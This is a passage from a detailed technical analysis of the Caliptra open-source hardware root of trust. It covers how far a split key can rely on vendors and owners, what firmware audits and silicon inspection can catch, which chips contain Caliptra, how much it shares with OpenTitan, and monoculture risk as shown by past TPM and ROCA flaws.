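A false certificate could also last a long time, because the format sets the expiry date at 31 December 9999. CHIPS Alliance recommends, but doesn't require, that vendors run an online service where others can check whether a certificate is still valid. A company that relies on this service learns about a forged certificate only if the vendor discovers the forgery and admits it. Web browsers reduce a similar problem by requiring public logs of the certificates that authorities issue, which makes false ones easier to spot. CHIPS Alliance's specification doesn't require such a log.

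This is probably the easiest way for a coerced vendor to comply, because it takes one signature and no product changes. The company's main protection is again a list of known chips, made when the owner installed them.

#### The firmware-signing keys

A vendor can sign an altered version of Caliptra's firmware, and its chips will run it, but their attestations will contain an unfamiliar hash. Because the source code is public, users don't have to ask the vendor which hashes are good.

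Caliptra's developers list the hash of each released ROM and firmware version in tables, with a link to the exact source code. They also wrote a command that regenerates the tables from the released files and can build some older ROMs from source. A vendor that ships the standard firmware should therefore produce hashes that anyone can look up.

The ROM hashes are less useful. The company can use them to check that a file matches the published ROM, but not that its chip contains that ROM. If the chip reports its own ROM hash, a malicious ROM can report the published hash instead.

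Most of the firmware on a host chip isn't Caliptra's, and vendors often keep its source code private, so a hash identifies the firmware without revealing what it does. If the vendor puts a backdoor in an official release, Caliptra will measure that release correctly, and the hash will match the one on the vendor's website.

#### The physical layout

The vendor can add circuits when it turns the public RTL into silicon. An added circuit might copy keys from a cryptographic engine to somewhere the host can read them, or turn off a check when a particular command arrives.

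Even an honest vendor doesn't build exactly what is on GitHub. CHIPS Alliance lists seven RTL files that it expects integrators to change or replace, mostly to set options or to use their factory's versions of circuits that control and synchronise clocks. An auditor therefore has to judge each difference between the vendor's files and the published ones, not just check whether they match.

CHIPS Alliance requires vendors to compare the finished circuit with the RTL, but this doesn't prove that the chip was made from that RTL. The vendor runs the comparison on its own files, and a dishonest vendor could send different files to the factory.

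Hidden circuits give an attacker the most power, but the vendor has to plan them before production, and several engineering teams have to miss them or keep quiet. A vendor that wanted one company's key share would probably forge a certificate instead. Hidden circuits make more sense against a customer that accepts only chips it has handled itself, or as a way to spy on many customers for years.

### What can the owner do about it?

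Caliptra gives the chip's owner two ways to limit the vendor's power: a second signature on firmware and a secret of the owner's own. These protections work best if the vendor is honest but somebody has stolen from it.

The owner's signature limits the vendor only if the chip's fuses contain a hash of the owner's key. CHIPS Alliance makes these fuses optional for vendors, and an owner can leave them blank. If the fuses are missing or blank, a thief with the vendor's signing keys can make up an owner key, sign the firmware with it and start the chip. The thief can't switch keys during a hitless update, though, and anyone who checks the FMC alias certificate can see the made-up key.

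If the owner burns the hash of its key into the chip, the vendor can't change Caliptra's firmware without the owner's signature. The owner can build the firmware from the public source code and sign only an image that matches. This protection assumes that the ROM checks the owner's signature, and the ROM is part of the vendor's silicon.

#### Field entropy

Field entropy gives a chip a new LDevID key that someone who copied the UDS before delivery can't compute. CHIPS Alliance tells the owner to record the new key, check all later attestations against it, and never again accept a different LDevID key on the basis of the IDevID key's signature.

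An owner can be tricked into recording the wrong LDevID key. A thief who has the UDS also has the chip's IDevID key, and can use it to certify a false LDevID key. If the owner registers chips over a network, the thief might intercept the exchange and register the false key. CHIPS Alliance therefore wants owners to register the LDevID key in a "clean room environment", with more evidence than a signature from the IDevID key.

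The amount of entropy also matters, because an attacker who has the UDS and the LDevID public key can guess the entropy, compute the resulting key and check whether it matches. With n unknown bits, this takes up to 2ⁿ guesses. CHIPS Alliance describes the space for entropy as four 8-byte slots in one passage and two 16-byte slots in another. Filling one 8-byte slot would leave 2⁶⁴ possibilities (about 18 billion billion), which a government with enough computers might be able to search, while filling a 16-byte slot would leave 2¹²⁸, which is far out of reach. An owner who isn't sure of the slot size is safer filling all of them, although a later owner then can't add any entropy.

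Chips that go back to the vendor for repair are another gap, because someone could copy their fuses after the owner has filled them.

Field entropy also can't protect an owner from a hostile design. The vendor has to provide the function that burns it in, which should mix a value from the owner with random bits from the chip. The owner never sees the result, so the vendor could design the chip to ignore the owner's value and burn in a number the vendor can predict. The owner would still see a new LDevID key, as expected.

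#### Customers who distrust the owner

None of this reassures a customer who distrusts the chip's owner. In the split-key example, the company uses a TEE largely to keep the key from that owner. Yet the owner decides whether to add field entropy, keeps the list of registered chips, holds the second firmware-signing key and has physical possession of the machine.

If the company relied on the owner's certificate for the LDevID key instead of the vendor's certificate, a dishonest owner could certify a key it had made on a laptop.

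The company can get stronger assurance by requiring the vendor's certificate for the IDevID key, that key's signature on the LDevID key, and the owner's confirmation that the LDevID key belongs to a registered chip. Neither the vendor nor the owner could then fake a chip alone, because the vendor can't add it to the owner's list and the owner can't get the vendor's signature. If the owner has added field entropy and the chip handles it correctly, a stolen UDS isn't enough to fake a chip either.

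Requiring signatures from both the vendor and the owner doesn't help if they work together or if one government can compel them both. It also doesn't help when the chipmaker is the owner, because one company then controls both signatures.

### Who audits the chipmaker?

Caliptra's Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone modify the design and sell chips containing the result, but they may not be able to call it Caliptra. According to Keysight's *Caliptra Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*, a manufacturer must complete a trademark audit before claiming that a product uses Caliptra. CHIPS Alliance (2025) plans to have the software kit for the MCU reviewed and audited as well.

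The Caliptra trademark gives vendors a commercial reason to follow the design, particularly if large buyers insist on the name. But the four founding companies, which control the trademark's licensing, all design chips themselves. They also buy from or compete with one another, so each has some reason to hold the others to the rules.

A trademark auditor can compare a vendor's source files with the public release and look for unexplained changes. This helps catch careless integration but is much less useful for detecting deliberate fraud, because the auditor still has to assume that the factory used the same files.

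The Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. programme (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement) covers firmware more broadly. A vendor hires an approved security firm, and NCC Group, one of those firms, explains that each review begins with a threat model. The depth of the review depends on which of three scopes the vendor has chosen, as Tetrel's *Open Compute Project* sets out:

- Scope 1 covers everything an attacker can reach from outside the chip, such as its external memory and debugging ports.
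- Scope 2 adds the connections between components inside the device.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks, including fault injection and side channels.

IOActive (2026), another approved reviewer, includes the build environment in Scope 1. A compromised build machine could produce altered firmware from clean source code.

The reviewer writes a long report for the vendor. Once the vendor is satisfied with its fixes, the reviewer writes a short signed report that software can read. The long report can stay private, and the vendor decides whether and when to publish the short one. According to NCC Group, nobody passes or fails a S.A.F.E. review. A published report shows that a review took place, so the company has to read what it covers and which problems remain.

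Another Open Compute Project document, S.O.L.I.D., sets minimum requirements for datacenter devices. Vendors declare whether they meet them, and Tetrel checks the declarations during its S.A.F.E. reviews.

S.A.F.E. is still valuable for firmware whose source code is private. Microsoft presents the reviews as a complement to Caliptra. Caliptra reports which firmware a chip loaded, and the review gives some assurance about what that firmware contains. If a short report lists the same hash as the attestation, the company knows that someone outside the vendor has examined that version. AMD was among the first to try publishing one, for its MI300X graphics processors.

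Comparing a report's hash with Caliptra's attestation works only if both hashes describe the same thing. A report might list the hash of a firmware file as stored on disk, while Caliptra measures the code the chip loads. Repacking the file changes the first hash but not necessarily the second. Keysight notes that S.A.F.E. is moving towards runtime measurements, which the company could compare directly with an attestation. Keysight also offers smaller reviews for firmware updates, since an old report doesn't cover a new version.

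These reviews reduce how much the company has to take on the vendor's word alone. A vendor that wants to hide a backdoor in its firmware has to get it past a reviewer or ship a version whose hash appears in no report. But the vendor pays the reviewer and selects the scope, and even a physical test under Scope 3 is meant to find ways to attack the chip, not circuits that shouldn't be there.

### Can anyone inspect the silicon?

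A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Laboratories can find many Trojans by photographing the circuits and comparing the photographs with the layout the designer sent to the factory. This usually destroys the chip, and it works only if the laboratory has a trustworthy copy of the layout.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues tested the method on four chips, made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes. One group made 40 small changes to the layout files, so that the files no longer matched the chips. The other group photographed the chips with an electron microscope and looked for the differences without knowing where they were.

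They found 37 of the 40. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest circuits. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that make up most of a digital chip, or about one in 3,000. At that rate, a block the size of Caliptra might produce a few hundred false alarms, which a small team could examine by hand.

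The results are encouraging for a vendor that wants to check its foundry, but less so for the company with the split key. Many datacenter processors now have far smaller circuits than the chip on which the team missed changes. The company also doesn't have the layout, because vendors keep it confidential. If it asked for a copy, a dishonest vendor could supply one that already contained the Trojan, and the photographs would match it.

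Caliptra's public RTL can't directly replace the layout, because the same RTL can produce many different layouts. A laboratory would have to identify every gate in the photographs, trace the wires between the gates and check whether the resulting circuit behaves like the RTL. It would also need to find where Caliptra ends and the vendor's own circuits begin.

#### Testing a sample

Since inspection destroys the chip, a buyer can test only a sample. If a fraction f of the chips contain a Trojan and the laboratory inspects k at random, the chance of missing every altered chip is

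(1 − f)ᵏ

even if the laboratory never overlooks a Trojan in a chip it examines. A Trojan in the factory's masks, the stencils that print the circuits, is in every chip made from them. Then f = 1, and one chip is enough. If someone has swapped in altered chips for 1% of a shipment, inspecting ten gives about a 90% chance of missing them all. The buyer would have to destroy about 300 to bring that down to 5%. And if an attacker has replaced only the one chip that will hold the company's share, no sample of other chips will reveal it.

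#### Trojans that are hard to see

In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues described a Trojan that could take up as little space as a single gate. It uses a capacitor next to an existing wire. The capacitor gains a little electric charge each time the wire switches, and the charge leaks away if the wire stops switching. An unusual sequence of instructions switches the wire often enough to fill the capacitor, and the Trojan then changes one bit in the processor.

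The researchers built this capacitor-based backdoor into a real chip with an open-source processor. A program without special privileges could use it to take full control, while ordinary test programs didn't trigger it. Reviewing the processor's RTL wouldn't have revealed the backdoor, because someone at the factory could add the capacitor after the design was finished. Photographs of the chip might reveal it, since the capacitor isn't in the original layout.

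Some Trojans don't add any structures. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to sabotage a circuit by changing only its dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts, so the wiring looked the same as before. They applied the idea to the design of Intel's random-number generator. The altered generator's output still passed standard tests of randomness, but an attacker who knew about the change could guess it. A year later, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues found that an electron microscope could reveal such changes, but a laboratory has to look for them specifically. Caliptra depends on a noise source from the vendor and checks it with simple statistical tests, so this kind of sabotage is a realistic concern.

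#### Inspection without destroying the chip

In 2023, Andrew Huang, a hardware designer who works on devices that users can verify, proposed a way to inspect chips without destroying them. Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, so Huang lit chips from the back at a wavelength of about 1,050 nanometres and photographed them with a slightly modified digital camera. A chip can stay on its circuit board if its back is exposed, but inspectors would first have to remove the cooler and metal lid from a datacenter processor.

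The images show the size and position of large blocks, but not single gates. Caliptra's published area and gate count imply roughly six gates per square micrometre, and a micrometre is about one wavelength of Huang's light. Huang therefore suggests combining the images with electronic self-tests. The tests check that the expected gates are present and working, and the images show whether there is room for a large extra circuit that could fake the test results. This could expose a crude substitution, but a Trojan the size of one gate would be too small to see. An outsider would also need the vendor's cooperation to run thorough tests on a commercial processor.

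X-rays can show much finer detail. In 2024, Tomas Aidukas and colleagues reported imaging part of a commercial 7-nanometre chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to make out individual transistors. But they used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays, and their sample was a tiny piece cut from the chip. They recorded about 14,000 resolution elements per second. If each element is a cube 4 nanometres wide, a layer one micrometre deep across all of Caliptra contains about 4 trillion of them and would take roughly nine years to image. Faster equipment may make this practical for checking samples, though probably not for checking each chip before use.

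Caliptra's openness therefore helps most with finding mistakes in the design, which anyone can inspect, and with detecting changes to Caliptra's firmware, which a vendor can't alter without producing an unfamiliar hash. For the chip itself, the company still depends on the vendor's signature on the IDevID certificate, because a copy of Caliptra with one extra circuit could carry that signature and send the same attestations as a faithful copy.

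## Which chips contain Caliptra, and how much do they share?

As of December 2026, the only chips publicly named as containing Caliptra are server management chips and storage drive controllers. AMD, Google and Microsoft have committed to using Caliptra in their datacenter chips, but none has publicly named a processor that contains it. No public evidence shows that NVIDIA has made a similar commitment. The company with the split model key therefore can't tell from public documents how many of its three chips have the same root of trust, and would have to ask each vendor.

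### What the four founders have said

According to the 2.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra is a "committed intercept" for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products. An intercept is the product generation in which a company plans to introduce a feature, but the phrase doesn't identify a specific chip or date. SemiAnalysis reported in 2022 that Google and Microsoft were aiming for 2024, with AMD soon after.

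AMD's next server processor, Venice, is already in production on a 2-nanometre process, according to StorageReview's *AMD EPYC “Venice” Enters 2nm Production at TSMC*. There is no public evidence on whether it contains Caliptra. Axiado, which makes security processors for servers, showed its own Caliptra-based chip working with two earlier generations of AMD server processors, but this isn't evidence that the AMD processors contain Caliptra. The AMD server answered the Axiado chip's requests for attestations, which it could do without Caliptra.

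Google has come closest of the four to describing Caliptra in use. Google (2024) presents it as part of Titanium, the security architecture of its cloud hardware, where it covers firmware on CPUs, GPUs and Google's own AI accelerators. Google doesn't name a chip or a version. Any chips in service when the description was published in September 2024 presumably had version 1.x, because the roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's slides puts version 2.0 in April 2025. Google also uses either Caliptra or Titan, its separate security chip, to protect its processors that encrypt network and storage traffic.

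*Azure Secure Hardware Architecture* (Kelly, 2025) lists Caliptra as one of five parts of the hardware security design for Microsoft's cloud, again without naming a chip. Another part is the Azure Integrated HSM, a key-protection chip that Microsoft builds into every new Azure server. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* says this chip has a hardware root of trust but doesn't identify that root of trust as Caliptra. It also describes combining the HSM with "open silicon roots of trust". The HSM's wide deployment is therefore not evidence that Caliptra is widely deployed. Bryankel reported "broad adoption" of Caliptra in 2025 but didn't name any products either.

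NVIDIA has signed the licence for contributing to the Caliptra specification, but the passage on commitments does not mention NVIDIA. Menting (2025) writes in *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* that NVIDIA has a proprietary root of trust for each family of its GPUs and data-processing units (chips that handle a server's networking and storage).

NVIDIA's documents are consistent with that. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how the ConnectX-9 network chip builds its certificates. Three come with the device's firmware image, the factory adds a fourth, and a "hardware root of trust" helps create more at each boot. The datasheet for the BlueField-4 data-processing unit (NVIDIA (2026)) lists secure boot with a hardware root of trust among its features. Neither description mentions Caliptra. ConnectX-9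 uses DICE and SPDM, as Caliptra does, but any chipmaker can implement these industry standards with its own circuits.

NVIDIA's offensive security team found one of the Caliptra flaws disclosed in 2026, but there is no public evidence that any NVIDIA product contains Caliptra. If NVIDIA's GPUs still use a proprietary root of trust, a key split between NVIDIA and AMD chips depends less on shared code than one might expect from the list of Caliptra's founders.

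### The products with Caliptra

| Product | Type of chip | Caliptra version and mode | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axiado AX2000 and AX3000 | Server security processor | 1.0, passive mode | On sale |
| ASPEED AST2700 | Server management chip | Unclear | In ASPEED's product range |
| ScaleFlux FC5116 | Drive controller | Probably 1.x, mode unclear | Announced in October 2024 |
| ScaleFlux FC6116 | Drive controller | 2.0, mode unclear | Samples for key customers due in late 2026 |

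Axiado has published the most detail. Its chip contains both Caliptra and a security enclave called the Secure Vault, which loads Caliptra's firmware and is the only component that can reach Caliptra's mailbox. Customers can configure the chip to bypass Caliptra and have the Secure Vault record the measurements instead. So a verifier who knows that a chip contains Caliptra still has to check that Caliptra signed the attestation.

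ServeTheHome reported that the AST2700 adds Caliptra to ASPEED's line of management chips, which sit on the motherboard and let administrators control a server remotely. The company wouldn't store a key share in one, but the same model could sit next to each of the three chips that hold shares.

ScaleFlux described the FC5116 as the first drive controller with Caliptra, according to StorageNewsletter (2024). That was before version 2.0 came out. For the newer FC6116, StorageNewsletter's *FMS 2026* (2026) lists "Caliptra 2.0 compliance", which doesn't show which ROM release the chip contains.

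Other companies are helping to develop Caliptra but haven't named a product that contains it. CHIPS Alliance counts Marvell and Nuvoton among the project's community, and Menting calls both "implied adopters". The programme CHIPS Alliance published for the October 2026 Open Compute summit included a talk by Marvell and Altera engineers, who proposed making Caliptra the only source of encryption keys for all the hardware blocks on a chip. Yet Marvell doesn't mention Caliptra in its description of its new Bravera SC6 drive controller, due to reach customers as samples in late 2026. It says the controller's security core is an Arm Cortex-M3, which is a different type from Caliptra's.

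Helping to develop Caliptra also doesn't mean that a drive maker ships it. Kioxia, Samsung and Solidigm helped to develop L.O.C.K., Caliptra's key-management system for drives. But in July 2026, Kioxia documented a drive controller whose security block also has a Cortex-M3 (KIOXIA, 2026). Samsung engineers were scheduled to discuss certifying L.O.C.K. at the summit, but Samsung hasn't named a drive that contains it.

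The evidence for Intel is weaker still. Its speaker was on a panel about running AI outside large datacenters, where Caliptra was one of several technologies discussed. The largest chipmakers still seem not to have announced individual product lines with Caliptra. Menting wrote in December 2025 that no vendor had, although ScaleFlux had done so a year earlier.

### Shared and separate layers

The table compares two chips from different vendors that both contain Caliptra.

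| Layer | Shared or separate? | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Caliptra's RTL | Shared | Differs between versions; vendors replace some basic circuits |
| Caliptra's ROM, FMC and Runtime | Shared | Differs between versions |
| Processor core (VeeR EL2) | Shared | Revised in version 2.0 |
| Adams Bridge | Shared | Only in version 2.0 and later |
| Cryptographic algorithms | Shared | Many chips without Caliptra use them too |
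| Fuse and lifecycle controllers | Shared in subsystem mode | The vendor's own in passive mode |
| MCU firmware | Partly shared | Vendors can build it from a common kit |
| Factory and process | Often separate | Two vendors may use the same foundry |
| Memories, fuses and noise source | Each vendor chooses | Two vendors may buy from the same supplier |
| UDS | Separate for every chip | Depends on honest manufacture |
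| Vendor's firmware-signing keys | Separate | An owner may use one second key for several vendors' chips |
| Certificate authority | Separate | An owner may certify every vendor's chips itself |
| Firmware version and patch date | Separate | An owner may update all its chips together |

#### The common design

The shared design is large for a block that takes up so little of the die. Caspia Technologies (2026), which sells tools for checking chip designs, counts more than 700 design files and 300,000 lines of RTL. Kelly's breakdown of the subsystem's gates shows where most of the circuitry is:

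- Adams Bridge has 521,368 gates, or about 32% of the total.
- The elliptic-curve engine, which handles ECDSA signatures, has 270,156 gates, or about 16%.
- Caliptra's processor core has 117,796, or about 7%.

The two engines that produce Caliptra's signatures make up nearly half of the subsystem, and every vendor that uses the same version gets both.

The Caliptra project wrote some of this code itself, took some blocks from elsewhere and modified others. The CHIPS Alliance integration specification points to public repositories for several blocks, including the VeeR core, the SHA-256 hashing engine and an internal bus. A flaw in a borrowed block could also affect chips without Caliptra.

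Vendors sign the firmware with their own keys, but they are supposed to sign the same code. At the 2022 launch, Bryan Kelly of Microsoft said that manufacturers would always have to sign Caliptra's firmware and that it had to be open source. According to SemiAnalysis' account of the launch, the project doesn't allow proprietary forks. Kelly's reason was that security technologies tend to get weaker as companies keep adding features. Separate keys protect one vendor if someone steals another's key, but they don't protect either vendor from a bug in the code they both sign.

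Chips without Caliptra can still use the same algorithms. If someone broke ECDSA mathematically, chips with private roots of trust that rely on it would be vulnerable too, but a mistake in Caliptra's circuit for computing ECDSA would affect only chips with that circuit.

#### How much depends on the version

Two chips with different versions of Caliptra can have much less in common than the name implies. Axiado's chips have version 1.0, which predates Adams Bridge, the MCU and the shared fuse controller. None of the five flaws disclosed in 2026 affects version 1.0, but some could affect a ScaleFlux controller with version 2.0.

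A chipmaker must choose a version of the ROM and RTL well before production and can't change it afterwards. Different vendors' chips will therefore probably contain a mix of versions for years, even if each vendor adopts the current release for every new design. The company should ask vendors for the exact ROM release as well as the Caliptra version, because only some 2.1 releases of the ROM have the flaw CVE-2026-11835.

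#### When vendors buy the same parts

CHIPS Alliance leaves the fuses, the noise source and the source of the UDS to each vendor, but vendors can buy all three from the same supplier. PUFsecurity (2026) sells a single block, PUFrt, that provides them. The company reports that ASPEED's Caliptra products contain PUFrt, as do some networking chips and security systems from several memory manufacturers. It doesn't name those other customers or say clearly whether their chips contain Caliptra. Axiado's chip also has a PUF, but Axiado doesn't identify its supplier.

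Rambus sells a block that surrounds Caliptra more completely. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes the block as sitting beside an unmodified Caliptra core and handling traffic between that core, the host processor and the rest of the chip. The block has its own processor, protected memory and cryptographic engines. Two vendors that bought it would share Caliptra and most of the hardware immediately around it.

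These purchases can make sense because a specialist may build a better noise source than a chipmaker's own team. But the company can't count them as separate layers without asking who supplied them.

ASPEED makes the AST2700 on a 12-nanometre process, according to ASPEED's *Server Management*, while AMD is making Venice on a 2-nanometre one. Such different processes need different physical layouts, memories and noise circuits, but both chips could still come from the same foundry, because one foundry can run many processes.

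#### Firmware and certificates above Caliptra

MCU firmware is specific to each vendor, but CHIPS Alliance supplies a development kit for it, written in the Rust programming language. The kit includes a reference ROM and Tock, a small operating-system kernel that isolates applications from each other. If a vendor adds only its own start-up steps, most of its MCU firmware could be shared code.

Vendors' chips may soon share another layer, OpenPRoT. MacDonald and colleagues describe it as an open-source firmware stack for chips that check the firmware of a server's other components before letting them start. Menting says that AMD leads the project and that OpenPRoT is intended to run on top of Caliptra.

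Certificates could become more centralised too. Engineers from Google and AMD are working on a standard way for datacenter operators and their tenants to install their own identity certificates on chips. A company that relied only on one operator's certificates would then depend on a single certificate authority for all three vendors' chips.

### Is OpenTitan different enough to be a second anchor?

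OpenTitan differs from Caliptra in its processor and boot code, but the two designs very probably share several supporting circuits, which matters to anyone who wants to avoid relying on Caliptra alone. Google already uses both, with Caliptra inside its processors and OpenTitan in the Titan chips on its motherboards. It gives the Titan chips their own power components and reset signals, so they are electrically independent of the rest of the machine.

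*TitanCFI* (2024) identifies OpenTitan's processor core as Ibex, whereas Caliptra's is VeeR EL2. OpenTitan also has its own ROM, and the first replaceable firmware it checks is different from Caliptra's. lowRISC, which develops OpenTitan, has a separate implementation of ML-DSA, so a flaw in Adams Bridge shouldn't carry over.

Caliptra and OpenTitan probably overlap in encryption, hashing and random number generation. At the 2026 summit, engineers from Google and lowRISC were due to present their testing of blocks for Caliptra 2.2, including AES (encryption), KMAC (hashing) and CSRNG (random numbers). OpenTitan has blocks with the same three names. Kelly's gate list for the Caliptra subsystem also includes a fuse controller, a lifecycle controller and circuits for collecting and distributing random bits, all of which have counterparts in OpenTitan. The names and lowRISC's involvement suggest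 that Caliptra adapted OpenTitan's blocks.

If it did, the overlap would be about 190,000 gates, or 12% of the subsystem, counting the blocks on Kelly's list that have OpenTitan counterparts. That figure leaves out KMAC, which the list doesn't show separately. The overlap would be smaller in passive mode, where the vendor provides its own fuse and lifecycle controllers.

Gate counts may understate how important these blocks are. In subsystem mode, the UDS seed can pass through several of them, so a flaw in one of them could expose a chip's identity. But Caliptra's developers may have changed the blocks enough that a flaw in one design isn't exploitable in the other. Both projects publish their RTL, so an engineer choosing OpenTitan as a second anchor can compare the two versions of each block.

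## Does a shared design make different vendors fail together?

A flaw in shared security code can make several vendors' products fail together, as has already happened with the TPM, an older kind of security component. Separate designs don't fail independently either, because different engineers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. How much the shared design harms the company with the split key therefore depends mainly on how many flaws reviewers miss and how quickly vendors can fix them.

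### The case against monoculture

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, made the best-known argument against monoculture, the wide use of one design. Their target was Microsoft Windows, which accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. The technical part of the argument has five steps:

1. Software contains flaws that nobody has found yet, and attackers exploit them.
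2. Computers with the same software have the same flaws, so an attacker who can break into one needs to guess very little about the next.
3. An attack can therefore spread from machine to machine without stopping, as the Nimda and Slammer worms did. Geer and colleagues call this cascade failure.
4. Spare machines protect against random faults, but not against a cascade, because the spares have the same flaw.
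5. Only a mixture of different systems limits the damage.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the US antitrust case, published the report. It says the authors reached their conclusions independently. The idea was older. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer says the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to apply the word "monoculture" to computers, in 1997.

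Most of the steps also apply to Caliptra. Its code has flaws, and chips with the same version share them. An attacker can identify the version from the firmware hashes in a chip's certificates.

The third step fits Caliptra badly. Caliptra isn't on a network, so a worm can't spread directly from one Caliptra to another. An attacker normally has to take over each host chip first, and different vendors' hosts have different weaknesses. But the attacker needs only two chips, not a cascade, to get the company's key.

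The fourth step matters most for the split key. If the company raises its threshold from two chips to three, an attacker who needs a separate exploit for each chip has to find one more, while an attacker who exploits a flaw in the shared design only has to use the same exploit again.

Microsoft later added some diversity within Windows itself. In 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble its code to resist worms and viruses, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Scrambling mainly stops attacks that depend on knowing where code or data is in memory. It would do less for Caliptra, because many of Caliptra's bugs are logic errors. MacDonald and colleagues classed 15 of 34 known security bugs in its core firmware as missing permission checks, faulty authentication, faulty signature checks, or gaps between checking something and using it.

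The usual reply, which Microsoft made when it presented Caliptra 2.1, is that one well-examined design can be safer than several obscure ones. This is true only if reviewers find most of the serious flaws before attackers do and the fixes reach every vendor in time. It also depends on how independent the private designs would have been.

### Flaws that TPM vendors copied

TPMs, which can also sign attestations, are the closest precedent for Caliptra. The Trusted Computing Group publishes the TPM specification with a reference implementation that vendors can build into their products. A mistake in that code can end up in separate chips, processor firmware and cloud companies' virtual TPMs.

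Quarkslab's *Vulnerabilities in the TPM 2.0 reference implementation code* describes two such mistakes, CVE-2023-1017 and CVE-2023-1018, in a function that decrypts part of a command. The function reads a two-byte length, moves past those two bytes, and then compares the length with the size of the buffer. But it doesn't subtract the two bytes it has already read. An attacker can therefore give a length that is two bytes too long, and the TPM writes two bytes past the end of the buffer. In the other flaw, the function reads two bytes from beyond the end of a command. In some products, an attacker might be able to run code inside the TPM, according to CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption*. (The center coordinates the disclosure of flaws that affect many vendors.)

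The CERT Coordination Center's *Out-of-Bounds read vulnerability in TCG TPM2.0 reference implementation* (2025) describes a later flaw in the reference code, CVE-2025-2884, which lets an attacker read memory that should be private. Two more became public in August 2026, when the center published *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (2026).

| Flaws | Some of those affected | Some that said they weren't | First report to a vendor or the standards group | Public | Fixes |
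|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2023-1017 and 1018 | Microsoft, VMware, IBM's code, an older Nuvoton chip | Infineon, STMicroelectronics | 24 November 2022 | 28 February 2023 | Google's ChromeOS code on 1 December 2022, Microsoft in March 2023, VMware expected in April |
| CVE-2025-2884 | AMD, Infineon, Qualcomm | Microchip, Samsung Semiconductor | 29 January 2025 | 10 June 2025 | Windows on 14 October 2025, Infineon's chips by 30 October |
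| CVE-2026-6726 and 6727 | AMD, Intel | Ampere, Meta | 20 April 2026 | 11 August 2026 | Several vendors had updates by August |

The 2026 flaws come closest to what the company fears. They affect both AMD and Intel, and an attacker with privileged access to the TPM's command interface may be able to use them to forge attestations. If the company had relied on TPM attestations from those two vendors, one set of flaws could have undermined the evidence for two of its three shares.

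Shared code didn't make every vendor fail together, though. Infineon said in 2022 that its TPMs were unaffected, but the 2025 flaw affected several of them. The effects also varied among products with the same faulty function. VMware reserved 65,536 bytes for commands that are normally at most 4,096 bytes, so two stray bytes were less likely to land on anything useful than in Microsoft's Hyper-V, which reserved exactly 4,096. Nuvoton's chip stopped responding until the computer restarted, but Nuvoton's *SA-003* says the attack doesn't corrupt the chip or its contents.

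Caliptra vendors may get less of this accidental protection. TPM makers adapt the reference code to their own products, whereas Caliptra vendors are supposed to use the design unchanged. Their chips still differ somewhat, and the effects of two of the Caliptra flaws disclosed in 2026 depend on how the vendor connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip.

#### How sharing slows down repairs

Companies that share code also have to coordinate fixes to it. Quarkslab reported the 2023 flaws to VMware and Microsoft and then to the CERT Coordination Center. On 2 December 2022, the number of vendors with access to the confidential report rose from 43 to more than 1,600, because computer makers wanted to consult their own suppliers. Three days later, the details appeared on a Linux distribution's public bug tracker. Google had meanwhile put its fix in a public code repository. VMware and Microsoft asked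 for more time, and some users were still waiting for a fix months after the leak.

Caliptra has fewer vendors but a similar problem. Its code is public, so publishing a fix also reveals the flaw. Each vendor must then build and sign the new firmware, and each owner must install it. A long delay wouldn't be unusual. Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025) dates the Windows updates for CVE-2025-2884 to four months after the flaw became public.

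Certification can complicate repairs. Nuvoton's firmware version 1.3.2.20 fully corrects the flaw in its chip, but it lacks the security certifications that some customers require. Vendors that want the US government's FIPS certification for Caliptra could also have to choose between approved firmware and repaired firmware.

Private copies have a different weakness, which is that a fix in one may not reach the others. In 2026, the maintainer of libtpms, an open-source TPM library, found that an earlier change had already fixed CVE-2026-6726 there. That change addressed a flaw with a 2021 CVE number that seemed specific to libtpms, and the reference code kept the problem for years. With a single shared codebase, the fix would have been available to everyone. But the second 2026 flaw did not affect libtpms because it normally uses a different library for the affected calculation, and a strict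 rule against changing the code would have removed that protection.

### One supplier behind many brands

The ROCA flaw of 2017 came from a single supplier, the German chipmaker Infineon. Its library for generating RSA keys produced primes of the form

p = k·M + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of many small primes and only k and a vary. A proper generator chooses from a vastly larger set of primes. Matúš Nemec and colleagues, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, showed that an attacker could use this structure to work out a private key from the public key. A 2,048-bit key would take up to about $40,000 of rented computing, and a 1,024-bit key less than $100. The attacker didn't need access to the device.

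Infineon's chips were in the TPMs of laptops from several brands, in YubiKey security keys and in national identity cards. A buyer who chose three brands to spread the risk could have ended up with the same key generator in all three.

The researchers told Infineon about the flaw in February 2017, and it became public that October. Microsoft released a workaround a few days before the announcement. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 750,000 affected identity cards in early November, and cardholders had until the end of March 2018 to update them. New firmware wasn't enough, because the old keys remained weak until somebody replaced them. A comparable mistake in how Caliptra's ROM generates keys would be worse, because nobody can replace a chip's IDevID key.

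ROCA is also evidence against secret designs. Infineon's library was private, and evaluators had certified products that contained it, yet the flaw went unnoticed for at least five years. Nemec and colleagues found it by studying the keys the chips produced, without seeing the source code.

### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

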